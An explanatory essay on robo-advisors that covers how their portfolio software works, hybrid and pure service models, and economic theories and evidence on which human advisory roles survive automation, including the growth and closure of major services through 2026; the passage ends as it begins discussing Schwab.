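# What the rise of robo-advisors predicts about human roles alongside AI advisors

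## What a robo-advisor does and what human advisors do

A robo-advisor is a service in which software chooses, buys and maintains a client's investment portfolio. To start, the client fills in an online form and transfers money. Firms began to offer the full service directly to the public after the financial crisis of 2008, in competition with human financial advisors. The history of robo-advisors is useful for studying automation because it can show which human work clients and firms kept when software took over portfolio management.

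FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, traced the history of the software behind robo-advisors in a 2016 report, part of which appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FINRA's Report On Digital Investment Advice*. Human advisors had for years used programs to profile clients, divide money between shares and bonds, and prepare sales proposals. In the late 1990s, some firms put simple allocation tools online for anyone to use. Firms that entered the market after 2008 let clients complete the whole process online, from the first questionnaire to the trades, without a human advisor.

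### Six functions of advice

A financial advisor does several jobs that have little to do with one another. Take a 45-year-old nurse with $50,000 in savings. Her advisor, or somebody at the advisor's firm, might do any of the following:

- *Managing the portfolio*: putting 60% of her money into shares and 40% into bonds, and keeping it that way.
- *Planning*: working out whether she should clear her credit card before she invests anything, and how much she needs to save for retirement.
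- *Explaining and reassuring*: taking her call when the market has dropped by a fifth and she wants to sell everything.
- *Handling unusual cases*: sorting out what to do when she inherits a third of a family farm.
- *Supervising the algorithm*: testing the code before it touches her account, and deciding whether to stop it trading on a day of panic.
- *Winning clients*: giving the talk at the hospital that brought her in.

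Investing is only one of the money problems that a household has to solve. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi also list ready cash, tax, housing and mortgages, credit card debt, and insurance. They see room for advice on all of these problems, and they describe human advice as labour-intensive, fragmented and aimed at the wealthy.

Human advisors have not always tailored portfolios carefully to each client. *Robo-Advising* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021) reviews a study by Foerster and colleagues of about 10,000 advisors and 800,000 clients at four Canadian institutions. Client characteristics, including age, income, wealth and risk tolerance, together explained 12% of the differences in how much risk clients took, while which advisor they had explained 22%.

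### One client's path through a robo-advisor

Suppose the nurse signs up with Wealthfront, a US robo-advisor that publishes its method in unusual detail. She starts by filling in a questionnaire. According to Wealthfront (2024), many financial advisors ask about 25 questions to gauge a client's attitude to risk, while Wealthfront asks only a few. Some concern her capacity to take risk, meaning whether she is likely to have enough money in retirement, and others concern her willingness to take it. The software combines the two into a risk score from 0.5 to 10, in steps of 0.5, and gives more weight to whichever is more cautious. Inconsistent answers also lower the score.

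Wealthfront, which sells algorithmic advice, believes that algorithms can judge risk better than the average traditional advisor. But regulators have worried about short questionnaires. In 2021 examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that some robo-advisors relied on "just a few data points", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021).

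The score leads to a model portfolio, a mix of investments that the firm has worked out beforehand. Wealthfront uses a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It looks for the mix with the highest expected return at a given level of risk:

maximise μ′w, subject to w′Σw = σ²

Here w lists the weights, the share of the portfolio in each type of investment, and μ lists each type's expected return after fund costs and tax. Σ records how much each type fluctuates and how far they move together, and σ is the firm's target amount of fluctuation. The weights must add up to one and none may be negative. Wealthfront also caps most types at 35% of the portfolio, and US shares at 45%. It solves the problem for twenty levels of risk in each of seven sets of portfolios, which differ by tax level, by whether the client lives in California, and by whether the account is for retirement.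 That makes 140 ready-made portfolios, and Wealthfront offers the nurse one of them.

The arithmetic in the first function is automatic, but people supply much of what goes into it. A small team now makes these judgments once for all clients. Nobody knows next decade's returns, so Wealthfront's investment team chooses the types of investment and blends the returns implied by market prices with forecasts from the firm's own model. Teams at other firms choose differently, and their portfolios vary widely. Bianchi and Brière cite a comparison of 53 robo-advisors in the US and Germany in 2019, in which the portfolio for a "moderate" client held 56% in shares on average, with a range of 14% to 100% across firms.

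Suppose the nurse's mix comes out at 60% shares and 40% bonds, and she holds one fund of each (a real Wealthfront portfolio has five to eight types of investment). The software buys index funds, which hold the securities in a published index without trying to pick winners. Nearly all are exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, whose units trade on a stock exchange like ordinary shares. They are cheap. In January 2026, the main US share fund and the main US bond fund on Wealthfront's published list each cost 0.03% a year (Wealthfront, 2026).

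The advisory fee is added to that. Most firms charge a percentage of assets under management, the total client money they look after, and quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Wealthfront charges 25 basis points, or 0.25%, so the nurse pays $125 a year on her $50,000, plus $15 for the funds. Bianchi and Brière put the usual range for human advisors at 0.75% to 1.5%, which would cost her $375 to $750 a year. She might not find one to take her, though, because many traditional advisors want at least $1 million, according to Wealthfront, whose own minimum is $500.

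#### Rebalancing

Markets then move, and the portfolio moves with them. Shares do well for a while, and the nurse's $50,000 now sits 66% in shares and 34% in bonds. She is running more risk than she signed up for. Rebalancing restores the original proportions:

| | Target | After the drift | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 60% ($30,000) | 66% ($33,000) | Sell $3,000 |
| Bonds | 40% ($20,000) | 34% ($17,000) | Buy $3,000 |

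The software needs a rule for when to rebalance. Betterment, another large US robo-advisor, uses a measure called drift, which its *How and when will my portfolio be rebalanced?* defines as the sum of all the deviations from target, divided by two. The nurse's shares are six points over target and her bonds six points under, so her drift is 6%. Betterment's default limit for most of its own portfolios is 3%, so its software would normally have traded earlier, at around 63/37. If bond prices stayed flat, shares would have to rise about 13.5% to reach that limit. Wealthfront also rebalances based on drift rather than on a schedule, and it checks holdings every day, according to its *How often do you rebalance my Automated Investing Account?*.

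Selling can trigger tax, so both firms rebalance with new deposits where they can. If the nurse deposited $5,000, the software could put all of it into bonds and reach 60/40 without selling anything. People can still override the software. Betterment's *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure* says the firm may postpone rebalancing on days of extreme trading, and may turn it off for particular clients when the firm judges that to be in their interest.

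A robo-advisor may also change the target allocation according to a set rule. Betterment recommends a retirement portfolio of 90% shares when the client is twenty or more years from retirement, and gradually lowers that to 56% at retirement age. Wealthfront keeps the target for an ordinary account the same until the client or the firm changes it.

#### Tax-loss harvesting

The last step is tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has fallen in order to claim the loss, and immediately buying something very similar to stay invested. US investors pay tax on their gains and may subtract their losses from them. If losses exceed gains, investors may deduct up to $3,000 of the excess from other income each year and carry the rest forward, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*.

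Suppose the nurse's $30,000 share fund falls by 10%. The software sells it for $27,000 and buys a different fund that tracks a nearly identical market. She now has a $3,000 loss to deduct, and if her combined tax rate is 25%, she saves $750 this year. But because her new fund cost $27,000 rather than $30,000, her taxable gain will be $3,000 larger when she sells it years later, and at a long-term rate of 15% she will owe an extra $450. She comes out $300 ahead, plus whatever the $750 earned in the meantime. If instead the new fund recovers and she sells it within the same tax year, the gain cancels the loss and she saves no tax.

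Tax-loss harvesting suits software. Wealthfront's software checks every purchase in every eligible account daily, while a traditional advisor, the firm says, typically does the job by hand at the end of the year. The software also has to avoid triggering the wash sale rule, which postpones the deduction if the investor buys the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days of the sale. The rule also covers a spouse's accounts. Wealthfront monitors the accounts it manages and lets clients link a spouse's, but it does not monitor a spouse's account at another firm. FINRA used a married couple with several accounts as its example of clients whom a harvesting algorithm may harm, because it can accumulate losses that the couple cannot use.

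The value of tax-loss harvesting depends heavily on who uses it. Wealthfront estimates that it typically more than covers the advisory fee for almost all its clients. Chaudhuri, Burnham and Lo (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Tax-Loss-Harvesting Alpha*, ran a harvesting strategy over the 500 largest US stocks from 1926 to 2018 and found a gain of 1.08% a year before trading costs, or 0.82% once they applied the wash sale rule. This is limited support for Wealthfront's estimate, because they assumed a short-term tax rate of 35% and harvested single stocks, which offer more losses than a fund that averages them together. Khang, Paradise and Dickson (2020), at the fund company Vanguard, tried more than 80,000 combinations of investor and market conditions. Their results ranged from no benefit, or a small cost, to more than 1% a year, and they concluded that the richest 2% of households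 probably gain the most, so the nurse should not expect much.

### Pure robo-advisors, hybrids and software for advisors

The nurse has not spoken to anyone so far. A *pure* robo-advisor offers no substantive contact with a human financial advisor. It may well have a phone number, but the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers warned that some firms provide only technical support staff, who can help with a password but not with a question about investing.

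A *hybrid* robo-advisor automates the portfolio in the same way, including the trading, but also gives clients access to human advisors. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2019) describes periodic or optional meetings and a "semi-dedicated" human relationship. The amount of contact varies widely. The SEC mentions advisors whom clients can reach by email but not by phone, limits on the number of meetings, and access only for accounts above a certain size. The research institute Brookings says that the human advisors explain the algorithm and help with related decisions, such as whether to open a retirement or college savings account.

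In a third arrangement, the client hires a human advisor who uses the software. Betterment, for example, rents its platform to independent advisors. They can build their own model portfolios, set limits on drift, and cap the taxable gains a household realises in a year. Betterment checks every automated rebalance against that cap. Much the same program might rebalance the nurse's account under any of the three arrangements, but they differ in whom she can talk to and who has the authority to change the settings.

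A "pure" robo-advisor gives clients no access to a human advisor, but the firm still needs people to choose the funds, test the code and find customers. According to SEC staff guidance, which opens Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a firm's employees typically oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account. FINRA explained that this oversight matters because a badly designed or badly coded algorithm can make systematic errors that hurt many investors at once.

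### Fixed rules and no conversation

Most robo-advisors used little that anyone would now call artificial intelligence. Bianchi and Brière report a survey by Beketov, Lehmann and Wittke of 219 robo-advisors in 28 countries, all founded between 1997 and 2017. About 40% used Markowitz's method or a variant of it, 27% assigned clients to sample portfolios on a predefined grid, and 14% used constant weights. Firms disclose too little for anyone to be sure what else was in the code, but Bianchi and Brière conclude that most relied on rather simple procedures. They also think firms had decent reasons for this, since a simple rule is easier to explain to a client and to defend to a regulator.

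The SEC staff had also seen questionnaires that gave clients no room to add context to their answers, and services in which no employee could ask a follow-up question. If the nurse says in one answer that she can live with large losses, and in another that she would sell after a small one, Wealthfront's software lowers her score. A human advisor would ask her what she meant, and might learn that she hopes to buy a house in two years, in which case much of the money should not be in shares.

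That gap matters for any comparison with the AI of 2026, because conversational AI (systems built on large language models that answer questions in ordinary language) can ask the nurse about the house and talk to her at midnight about a falling market. Robo-advisors automated the first of the six functions and left explaining and most planning to people, or left them undone. Clients in the 2010s who paid extra to reach a human advisor did so when the alternative was a web form and a page of frequently asked questions.

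## What economic theory predicted for human advisors

By 2015, economists and psychologists had several theories relevant to why people might keep paying for human advice once software could do the investing. None was specifically about robo-advisors, so we have to infer what each implies for the six functions of advice. The theories disagree about which functions will stay human, and disagree even more about how long they will stay so.

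### Tasks that software can take over

A job is made up of many tasks, and software rarely takes over all of them. The labour economist David Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that computers replace workers in routine tasks, which can be written down as rules, and make workers more valuable in tasks that require problem-solving, adaptability or creativity. Rebalancing is routine because Betterment's rule for it can be stated in one sentence, but working out what the nurse should do with a third of a family farm requires problem-solving.

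Suppose an advisor works 1,800 hours a year, and each client requires six hours of portfolio work and six hours of conversation. She can serve 150 clients. If software takes over the portfolio work, she can serve 300 and charge each less. Whether firms then need more advisors depends on how many new clients the lower price attracts. If the number of clients doubles, firms need as many advisors as before, and if it grows by only half, they need a quarter fewer.

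Autor illustrated the point with bank tellers in a talk of the same title. The US had about 250,000 of them in 1970 and about 500,000 some 45 years later, although cash machines had spread everywhere in between. Banks needed fewer tellers in each branch, but they opened more branches, and tellers spent more of their time on selling and on customers' problems. (Their number has fallen since.)

Automation can also create new tasks, such as supervising a robo-advisor's algorithm, which includes testing its rebalancing code. Economists call this effect reinstatement, as opposed to displacement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), a study of Vanguard's hybrid robo-advisor, cites Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) on both effects.

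This theory predicts that software will manage the portfolio, while people will keep planning, unusual cases and supervision. Demand for people falls only when software can do more, regardless of how long a client has used the service. Explaining and reassuring may not stay with people, because although nobody in 2015 could write down rules for calming a frightened client, a large language model does not need such rules.

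### Trust and the price of advice

In task models, clients want the work done well and cheaply. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) starts from evidence that many clients get neither. The average US mutual fund trailed a passive strategy by about 0.65% a year after fees, and many investors also paid a broker or advisor to pick such funds. The paper argues that many people are too nervous to take financial risk alone and will pay to take it with someone they trust, much as patients prefer their own doctor to an equally qualified stranger. This trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and "schmoozing" rather than past performance.

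In their model, an investor values her future wealth c as follows:

u = E(c) − (a/2) Var(c)

E(c) is the wealth she expects, Var(c) is its variance, and a measures how much risk bothers her. The unusual feature is that a depends on who manages the money, and is lower with a manager she trusts. Suppose she puts a share x of her money into a risky fund that is expected to beat cash by R, has variance σ², and costs her a fee f. Her utility, over and above what cash would give her, is

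x(R − f) − (a/2)x²σ²

and it is highest when

x = (R − f) / (aσ²)

*Money Doctors* doesn't include a robo-advisor, but one can treat the software as the less trusted of two managers. Suppose R is 6% and the fund's standard deviation is 20%, so σ² is 0.04. The nurse has $50,000, both managers would buy her the same fund, and risk bothers her twice as much when software manages her money. The fee applies only to the money she puts in the fund.

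| | Trusted human | Robo-advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of risk, a | 2 | 4 |
| Fee, f | 1% | 0.25% |
| Share she puts at risk, x | 62.5% | 35.9% |
| Expected gain over cash, after the fee | $1,563 | $1,033 |
| The same, less her discomfort at the risk | $781 | $517 |

She chooses the human, who charges four times as much as the robo-advisor. She also expects to end up richer with the human, who has no skill at investing, because she trusts the human enough to put more money into the fund. She would leave only if the human charged more than about 1.93%. If she trusted the robo-advisor equally, she would use it to put 72% of her money into the fund and would pay the human no more than 0.25%.

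When two managers compete for many such clients, Gennaioli and colleagues show that both will charge

f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2

where θ runs from 0, if every client trusts both managers equally, to 1, if clients differ widely in how much more they trust one than the other. With R at 6%, the fee runs from nothing to 1.5%. The general level of anxiety drops out of the formula. If clients came to trust software as much as people, competition would remove the premium for human advice even if everybody remained as nervous as before.

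The model also gives managers an incentive to go along with their clients' mistaken beliefs. A manager's profit rises with the square of the return that the client expects, because a client who expects more invests more and pays a higher fee. If a client believes that technology shares will beat cash by 8% when the truth is 6%, a manager who doesn't correct her earns 78% more from her business. The model therefore predicts that clients with a human advisor take more risk and pay more in fees, but not that they hold better portfolios. A hybrid robo-advisor may limit the damage, since the algorithm picks the funds and the human only has to reassure the client.

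Weber, Germann and Loos, in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested the premise in a laboratory. Participants first played a trust game, in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. They then invested through managers whose trustworthiness was measured by how much they had returned. Investors took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy manager, even at a higher cost. This supports the link between trust and risk-taking, but both managers were people. The equations don't require the trusted party to be human, and a familiar firm that advertises well might earn the same trust for its software.

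### Reluctance to rely on algorithms

Separate evidence suggests that people hold software to a harsher standard. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on when people choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, a habit the paper calls algorithm aversion.

In one of them, 361 people at a university laboratory played the role of admissions officers. They used real application files to forecast how well business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's results on 15 students, to make 15 forecasts of their own and see the results, to do both, or to do neither. Each participant then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus, which paid $1 for each of ten further forecasts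 within five percentiles of the truth.

Betting on the model was worth more on average, $1.78 against $1.38, yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. They rated their confidence in the model at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, against about 3.1 among those who had not seen it. Seeing themselves make larger mistakes barely changed their confidence in their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these people were clearly less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. The pattern also appeared in a task about airline traffic, where the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

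The version most relevant to financial advice had participants choose between the model and another person, as a client does. They were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it err, though they seemed more willing to choose it over a stranger than over themselves. They also rated the human better at spotting exceptions and learning from mistakes, which suggests that clients would want a person for unusual cases.

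Applied to robo-advisors, these results imply that clients will leave a pure robo-advisor after its first visible losses, and more readily than they would leave a human advisor who lost as much. Someone who can explain the loss should be worth paying for. But the participants were mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, and each made a single choice, so the experiments cannot show how long the reluctance lasts.

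Later work has narrowed the claim a good deal. The same researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's in a range of estimation and forecasting tasks.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, used 163 studies with about 82,000 participants to try to reconcile findings that people avoid AI with findings that they prefer it. People favoured AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans, by half a standard deviation. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example where people favour AI and skin cancer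 diagnosis as one where they favour humans. By that standard, a client might leave rebalancing to software but still want a person for planning.

Aversion to AI also seems to be shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of consumer experiments, found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. The effect was smaller in more realistic settings and close to zero in the most recent years. But some aversion may persist when people have to act on advice. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, another meta-analysis found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluated it.

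### Advice that clients cannot judge

Participants in the forecasting experiments learned the right answer within seconds, but a financial advisor's clients may never learn whether the advice was right. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term *credence goods* for things whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary.

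Investment returns are so noisy that much financial advice fits the description. Suppose bad advice costs the nurse 1% a year, and the gap between her return and a well-advised client's varies by about five percentage points from year to year. She would need about 100 years of statements before the average shortfall reached twice its standard error, a common test for distinguishing a real difference from luck. She can check an index fund more easily by comparing it with the published index. Planning is harder to check because she will never see the retirement she would have had under a different plan.

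A seller can exploit a client's reliance on advice. Gennaioli and colleagues cite a study by Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer, who found that investors who relied more on advice traded more and were more likely to buy the products that salespeople had incentives to sell. A client who cannot judge the advice has good reason to want an adviser who could lose their reputation or licence if it is bad, or be sued for breach of fiduciary duty, an investment adviser's legal duty to act in the client's best interest.

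It follows that people will go on supervising the algorithm, and that clients will value having someone who is accountable for the plan. The weak point is that a company could be accountable instead of a person. If the nurse can sue Wealthfront, she may not care whether she can also phone an advisor. Some clients may want someone to blame, but they can apparently blame software too. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) cites experiments by Holzmeister and colleagues in which the wish to shift blame contributed to decisions to delegate to algorithms as well as to people.

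### Staying invested without a human

Lambrecht and colleagues' own experiment suggests an alternative to the predictions about reassurance, although it had no human advisors. In 2022 they gave 742 people in Britain £50 each in experimental money to invest over ten weeks, and paid 100 of them the value of their final portfolios. One group invested alone, another received an algorithm's recommendations, and a third used software that carried out the recommendations unless the participant overrode it.

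By the last week, 39% of those investing alone had put everything into the cash-like asset, which lost 10% a week, compared with 25% of those who received recommendations and 0.4% of those whose software acted by default. People with the default software stayed invested without anyone to reassure them, because doing nothing left them in the market. If real clients behave the same way, a pure robo-advisor should keep most of its clients in a downturn, and reassurance would matter less than *Money Doctors* and algorithm aversion imply.

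There are two reasons for caution. Participants with automatic investing strayed further from the algorithm's choices after a week in which every risky asset lost money, much as Dietvorst and colleagues would expect. And few people panic over £50 that they were given to invest and will probably never receive, whereas the nurse would be watching her own savings. Offering a robo-advisor also didn't attract more people, since almost 80% of each group signed up with or without the offer. That fits the idea that winning clients takes something other than a good algorithm.

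### Whether experience reduces the demand for humans

If clients want a human only because the software is new to them, the hybrid robo-advisor is temporary. Greig and colleagues built a model that distinguishes three reasons a client might want a human advisor. She may be pessimistic about the algorithm's returns or uncertain about them, or she may dislike dealing with an algorithm. A human can ease all three concerns, but the first two are beliefs, which change with evidence.

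In the model, a client starts with an opinion of the algorithm and revises it each time she sees a return. If her initial opinion carries as much weight as k months of returns, then after t months its share in her current opinion is

k / (k + t)

With k at 12, that comes to a half after one year, a quarter after three and a tenth after nine. She also reacts less and less to each new return, so a human advisor is most useful in a new client's first downturn. Dislike of dealing with software does not shrink this way and may be just as strong in the tenth year as in the first. Greig and colleagues concluded from Vanguard's client records that dislike and uncertainty mattered more than pessimism, so on their estimates only part of the demand would fade.

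In effect, the credence-goods argument assumes that k is very large. When returns reveal little about the quality of advice, a sensible client hardly updates her beliefs, and her wish for someone accountable lasts for decades. *Money Doctors* also implies lasting demand, but only because Gennaioli and colleagues assume that trust is permanent and does not respond to returns. Since they trace trust partly to familiarity, one could equally argue that ten uneventful years with a robo-advisor would build trust in it.

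Dietvorst and colleagues found that experience made people less willing to use an algorithm, which looks like the opposite of what Greig and colleagues predicted. This may be partly because people expected too much at first. In the largest airline experiment, participants who received no feedback expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. An early disappointment could therefore drive clients towards human advisors, though a longer record could bring them back.

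Experiments with repeated choices suggest that clients change their minds about which kind of advisor they prefer. In *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, participants often abandoned their initial preference. They came to favour whichever advisor, human or algorithm, steered them to options that did better most of the time, even when those options were worse on average. An advisor of either kind could therefore keep clients while costing them money.

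The table sets out what each account implies, and what would count against it.

| Account | Functions most likely to stay human | Demand for humans as clients gain experience | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task models | Planning, unusual cases, supervising the algorithm | Unchanged until software improves | Clients pay people for work that software does equally well |
| Money Doctors | Explaining and reassuring, winning clients | Lasts, if trust does | Clients with a trusted advisor take no more risk than others |
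| Algorithm aversion | Explaining and reassuring, unusual cases | Rises after early losses, then fades unless dislike drives it | Equal losses drive away as many clients of humans as of software |
| Credence goods | Supervising the algorithm, answering for the plan | Lasts | Clients do not care who is accountable |
| Automatic investing | Winning clients, perhaps | Low from the start | Clients of pure robo-advisors sell in downturns as often as people investing alone |

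## Which robo-advisors grew, which closed, and where humans were added

The first robo-advisors offered the public no human advice, and the firms that followed them tried many mixtures of software and people. How these firms fared is a rough first test of the theories. If nervous clients need a person they trust, as *Money Doctors* assumes, pure robo-advisors should have stayed small or started hiring advisors. Lambrecht and colleagues found, in an experiment with experimental money, that most people stay invested so long as doing nothing keeps them invested. If that holds for real clients, pure robo-advisors could have grown large without anyone to reassure them. Both outcomes occurred to some extent, and firms also opened and closed services for reasons largely unrelated to either theory.

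### Start-ups and their larger rivals

Jon Stein founded Betterment in 2008 and opened it to clients in 2010. Renaissance Capital's *Digital financial advisory platform Wealthfront files for an estimated $250 million IPO* (2025) dates Wealthfront's founding to 2007, but the company didn't launch its automated accounts until 2011. Those accounts held $79.5 million within a year, according to Wealthfront. At today's fee of 0.25%, that would bring in about $200,000 a year, hardly enough to pay a few engineers.

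Larger firms that already had millions of customers entered in 2015. The brokerage Charles Schwab launched Intelligent Portfolios, which charges no advisory fee, and Vanguard launched a hybrid, Personal Advisor Services. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought the start-up FutureAdvisor for $152 million, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan shuttering robo-advisor citing low profits*.

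Vanguard's hybrid service soon had by far the most client money of any robo-advisor, hybrid or pure. But Quartz reported in 2017 that most of it came from existing Vanguard customers who had switched to the service. These customers already trusted Vanguard, and Vanguard didn't have to find them. The service's size therefore reflects Vanguard's customer base as well as any demand for human advice, and we can't tell from the total alone how much each contributed.

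Betterment and Wealthfront are easier to compare, because both were start-ups with similar portfolios and clients. In 2017 they made opposite decisions about human advisors. Betterment, which had begun as an all-digital service, gave clients on its premium plans access to human advisors. Later that year it let anyone with an account text them and get a reply in about 24 hours. The advisors made suggestions on matters such as how to save for a house or which type of account to open, so Betterment had added people for planning rather than for choosing investments. Wealthfront remained, in Quartz's phrase, "100% robot". It was betting that people in their twenties and thirties would rather work things out in an app than chat with an advisor.

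By early 2019 the four firms looked like this:

| Service | Client money, early 2019 | Access to human advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's hybrid | $115 billion | Part of the service |
| Schwab | $37 billion | In a paid tier |
| Betterment | $16 billion | In premium plans, with text messages for others |
| Wealthfront | $11 billion | None |

The largest service was the one built most closely around people, and the smallest was the one without them. This gives some support to the case for human advice, but existing customers may also explain the difference, because the two largest services belonged to the two firms that had millions of customers before launching them. The gap between the start-ups was only $5 billion.

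That gap later closed and then, on the headline figures, reversed. Betterment managed $45 billion by April 2024, about twice as much as at the end of 2020, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman strikes deal to exit robo business* (2024). Wealthfront had reached $50 billion in 2023, and it held $100.5 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Lambe's *Wealthfront Adds $532 Million in September Net Deposits* (2026). So Wealthfront, which refused to hire advisors, grew at least as fast as Betterment, which hired them.

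The comparison is less favourable to Wealthfront without cash. Nearly half of the $100.5 billion sits in accounts that pay interest and involve no investment advice. Wealthfront's investment accounts held about $38 billion in January 2025, while Betterment had $45 billion nine months earlier, so Betterment may well have stayed ahead in the business both firms started in. Betterment had also taken over other firms' clients by then. Adding humans seems to have been neither necessary for growth nor obviously harmful to it.

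### The forecast of $2 trillion

Early forecasts were far higher than any of these figures. In 2015, the consultancy A.T. Kearney projected that robo-advisors would manage over $300 billion in 2016 and over $2 trillion by 2020 (cited in Fulk, Grable and colleagues, 2018, *Who uses robo-advisory services, and who does not?*). That implies growth of about 61% a year for four years.

Vanguard, Schwab, Betterment and Wealthfront together held $179 billion in early 2019. Even if these four had only half of the market, the total would have been about $360 billion, and it would have had to grow more than fivefold in under two years to reach the projected $2 trillion. The projection was much too high, at least for services like theirs.

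It is harder to say exactly how much too high, because people count different assets. If the nurse has $50,000 in Wealthfront's automated portfolio and another $40,000 in its cash account, Wealthfront's "platform assets" include all $90,000, although the software is investing only $50,000 of it. Across the whole firm, Wealthfront had $100.9 billion on its platform in August 2026, of which $55.8 billion was in investment accounts, according to *Wealthfront Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Sanders, 2026).

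Suppose the nurse hires an independent advisor who manages her portfolio on Betterment's platform. One analyst might count her $50,000 as robo-advised because Betterment's software does the trading, while another might count it as ordinary human advice because she deals only with her advisor. Hybrids raise the same question on a larger scale. Vanguard's hybrid accounted for 64% of the $179 billion, so counting only services without human advice would have excluded most of the market.

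Some definitions are broader still. Fulk and colleagues use "robo-advisor" for any automated investment or financial planning service designed for the mass market, and they note that such services had expanded into budgeting, mortgages and tax. A budgeting app may manage no money. A firm's reported assets may also include a lot of money that has nothing to do with robo-advice. Wealthsimple (2026), a Canadian firm that began with automated portfolios, reported $169.2 billion in assets and 3.8 million clients in November 2026, but those figures cover chequing accounts and business products as well as investing.

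Including hybrids makes human advice look essential to the industry, and including cash makes the largest pure robo-advisor look about twice as successful at giving investment advice as it has been. Wealthfront's early 2019 figure includes little cash, since the firm had barely started to offer cash accounts. Its investment accounts therefore grew from about $11 billion to $55.8 billion in roughly seven and a half years, or by about 24% a year. That growth is impressive, but a good part of it came from rising markets, and it is well below A.T. Kearney's 61%.

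### Firms that gave up

In 2017 Shane Williams, who co-led a robo-advisor at the Swiss bank UBS, told Quartz that some start-ups would fail, others would be bought, and only a few would succeed in the long term. In the US, though, many of the best-known exits were by big financial firms, including UBS.

| Service | What happened | Where the clients went | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock's FutureAdvisor | Sold in 2023 | Ritholtz Wealth Management, a human advisory firm | None in American Banker's report |
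| JPMorgan Automated Investing | Closed in 2024 | JPMorgan accounts that they run themselves | Did not scale or make a profit |
| Goldman Sachs' Marcus Invest | Closed in 2024 | Betterment, unless they opted out | Goldman was retreating from consumer banking |
| Ellevest's automated accounts | Transferred in 2025 | Betterment | To concentrate on planning and wealth management |
| UBS Advice Advantage | Closed in 2025 | Not reported | None in InvestmentNews' report |
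| U.S. Bank Automated Investor | Closed in 2025 | Not reported | None in InvestmentNews' report |

Explaining why JPMorgan closed its robo-advisor, a spokeswoman told American Banker that robo-investing "hasn't scaled or become profitable for many, including us", and that the bank would concentrate on its self-directed and advisor-led services. InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025) later attributed the closure to weak client demand. That is a reasonable reading, but a service can satisfy its clients and still be too small to make a profit.

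Size matters so much because most of a robo-advisor's costs are fixed. Writing, testing and supervising the software costs much the same for 10,000 clients as for a million. Goldman launched Marcus Invest in 2021, accepted accounts as small as $1,000, and announced more than 10,000 accounts within a few months. If each had held $10,000, a fee of 0.25% would have brought in $250,000 a year. That is very little revenue for an investment bank, and its executives could reasonably close the business even if every client was satisfied.

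Goldman's sale to Betterment was also part of a wider change of plan. The bank had hoped to build a consumer business around its savings accounts, but its president, John Waldron, said "it's a lot harder than we thought it was". Goldman kept the deposits, which gave it cheap funding, and wanted to focus more on wealthy clients. The price was expected to be immaterial, and Betterment took on no Goldman technology or staff.

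Where the clients went may be more informative than why the services closed. JPMorgan turned its clients' accounts into ordinary brokerage accounts and told them that they would be solely responsible for what they bought and sold. If the bank had found that these clients wanted human advice, we might expect it to have moved them to human advisors. Goldman's and Ellevest's clients went to another robo-advisor, though one that also employs human advisors. Only FutureAdvisor's clients went to a firm built around human advisors.

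So the closures suggest that a large institution can earn more by putting its effort elsewhere, often into human advice for richer clients. They are poor evidence that clients rejected software in favour of people. Nikhil Sharma of the consultancy Capco drew a similar lesson from JPMorgan's exit. He told American Banker that the real strength of digital services was in attracting customers and connecting them with advisors, although robo-advisors had once seemed able to replace human advisors altogether. In his view, software takes over part of the sixth function, winning clients, and people do the work for which the firm can charge more.

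Betterment and Wealthfront could not retreat in the same way, because they had no older business to return to. They had to make automated investing profitable or find something else to sell with it. Betterment laid off 28 people and closed its Philadelphia office in early 2023. David Goldstone of Condor Capital, an investment firm that ranks robo-advisors, suggested that it might be time for them to prove they could be profitable on their own. New firms still kept entering the market. That June, the British firm Revolut launched a robo-advisor for Americans, charging 0.25% a year.

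### Schwab keeps the software and drops the humans

Most closures are weak evidence about human advisors because the whole service disappeared at once. Schwab's decision is more useful because the firm ran two versions of Intelligent Portfolios, one with human advisors and one without, and kept only the one without.

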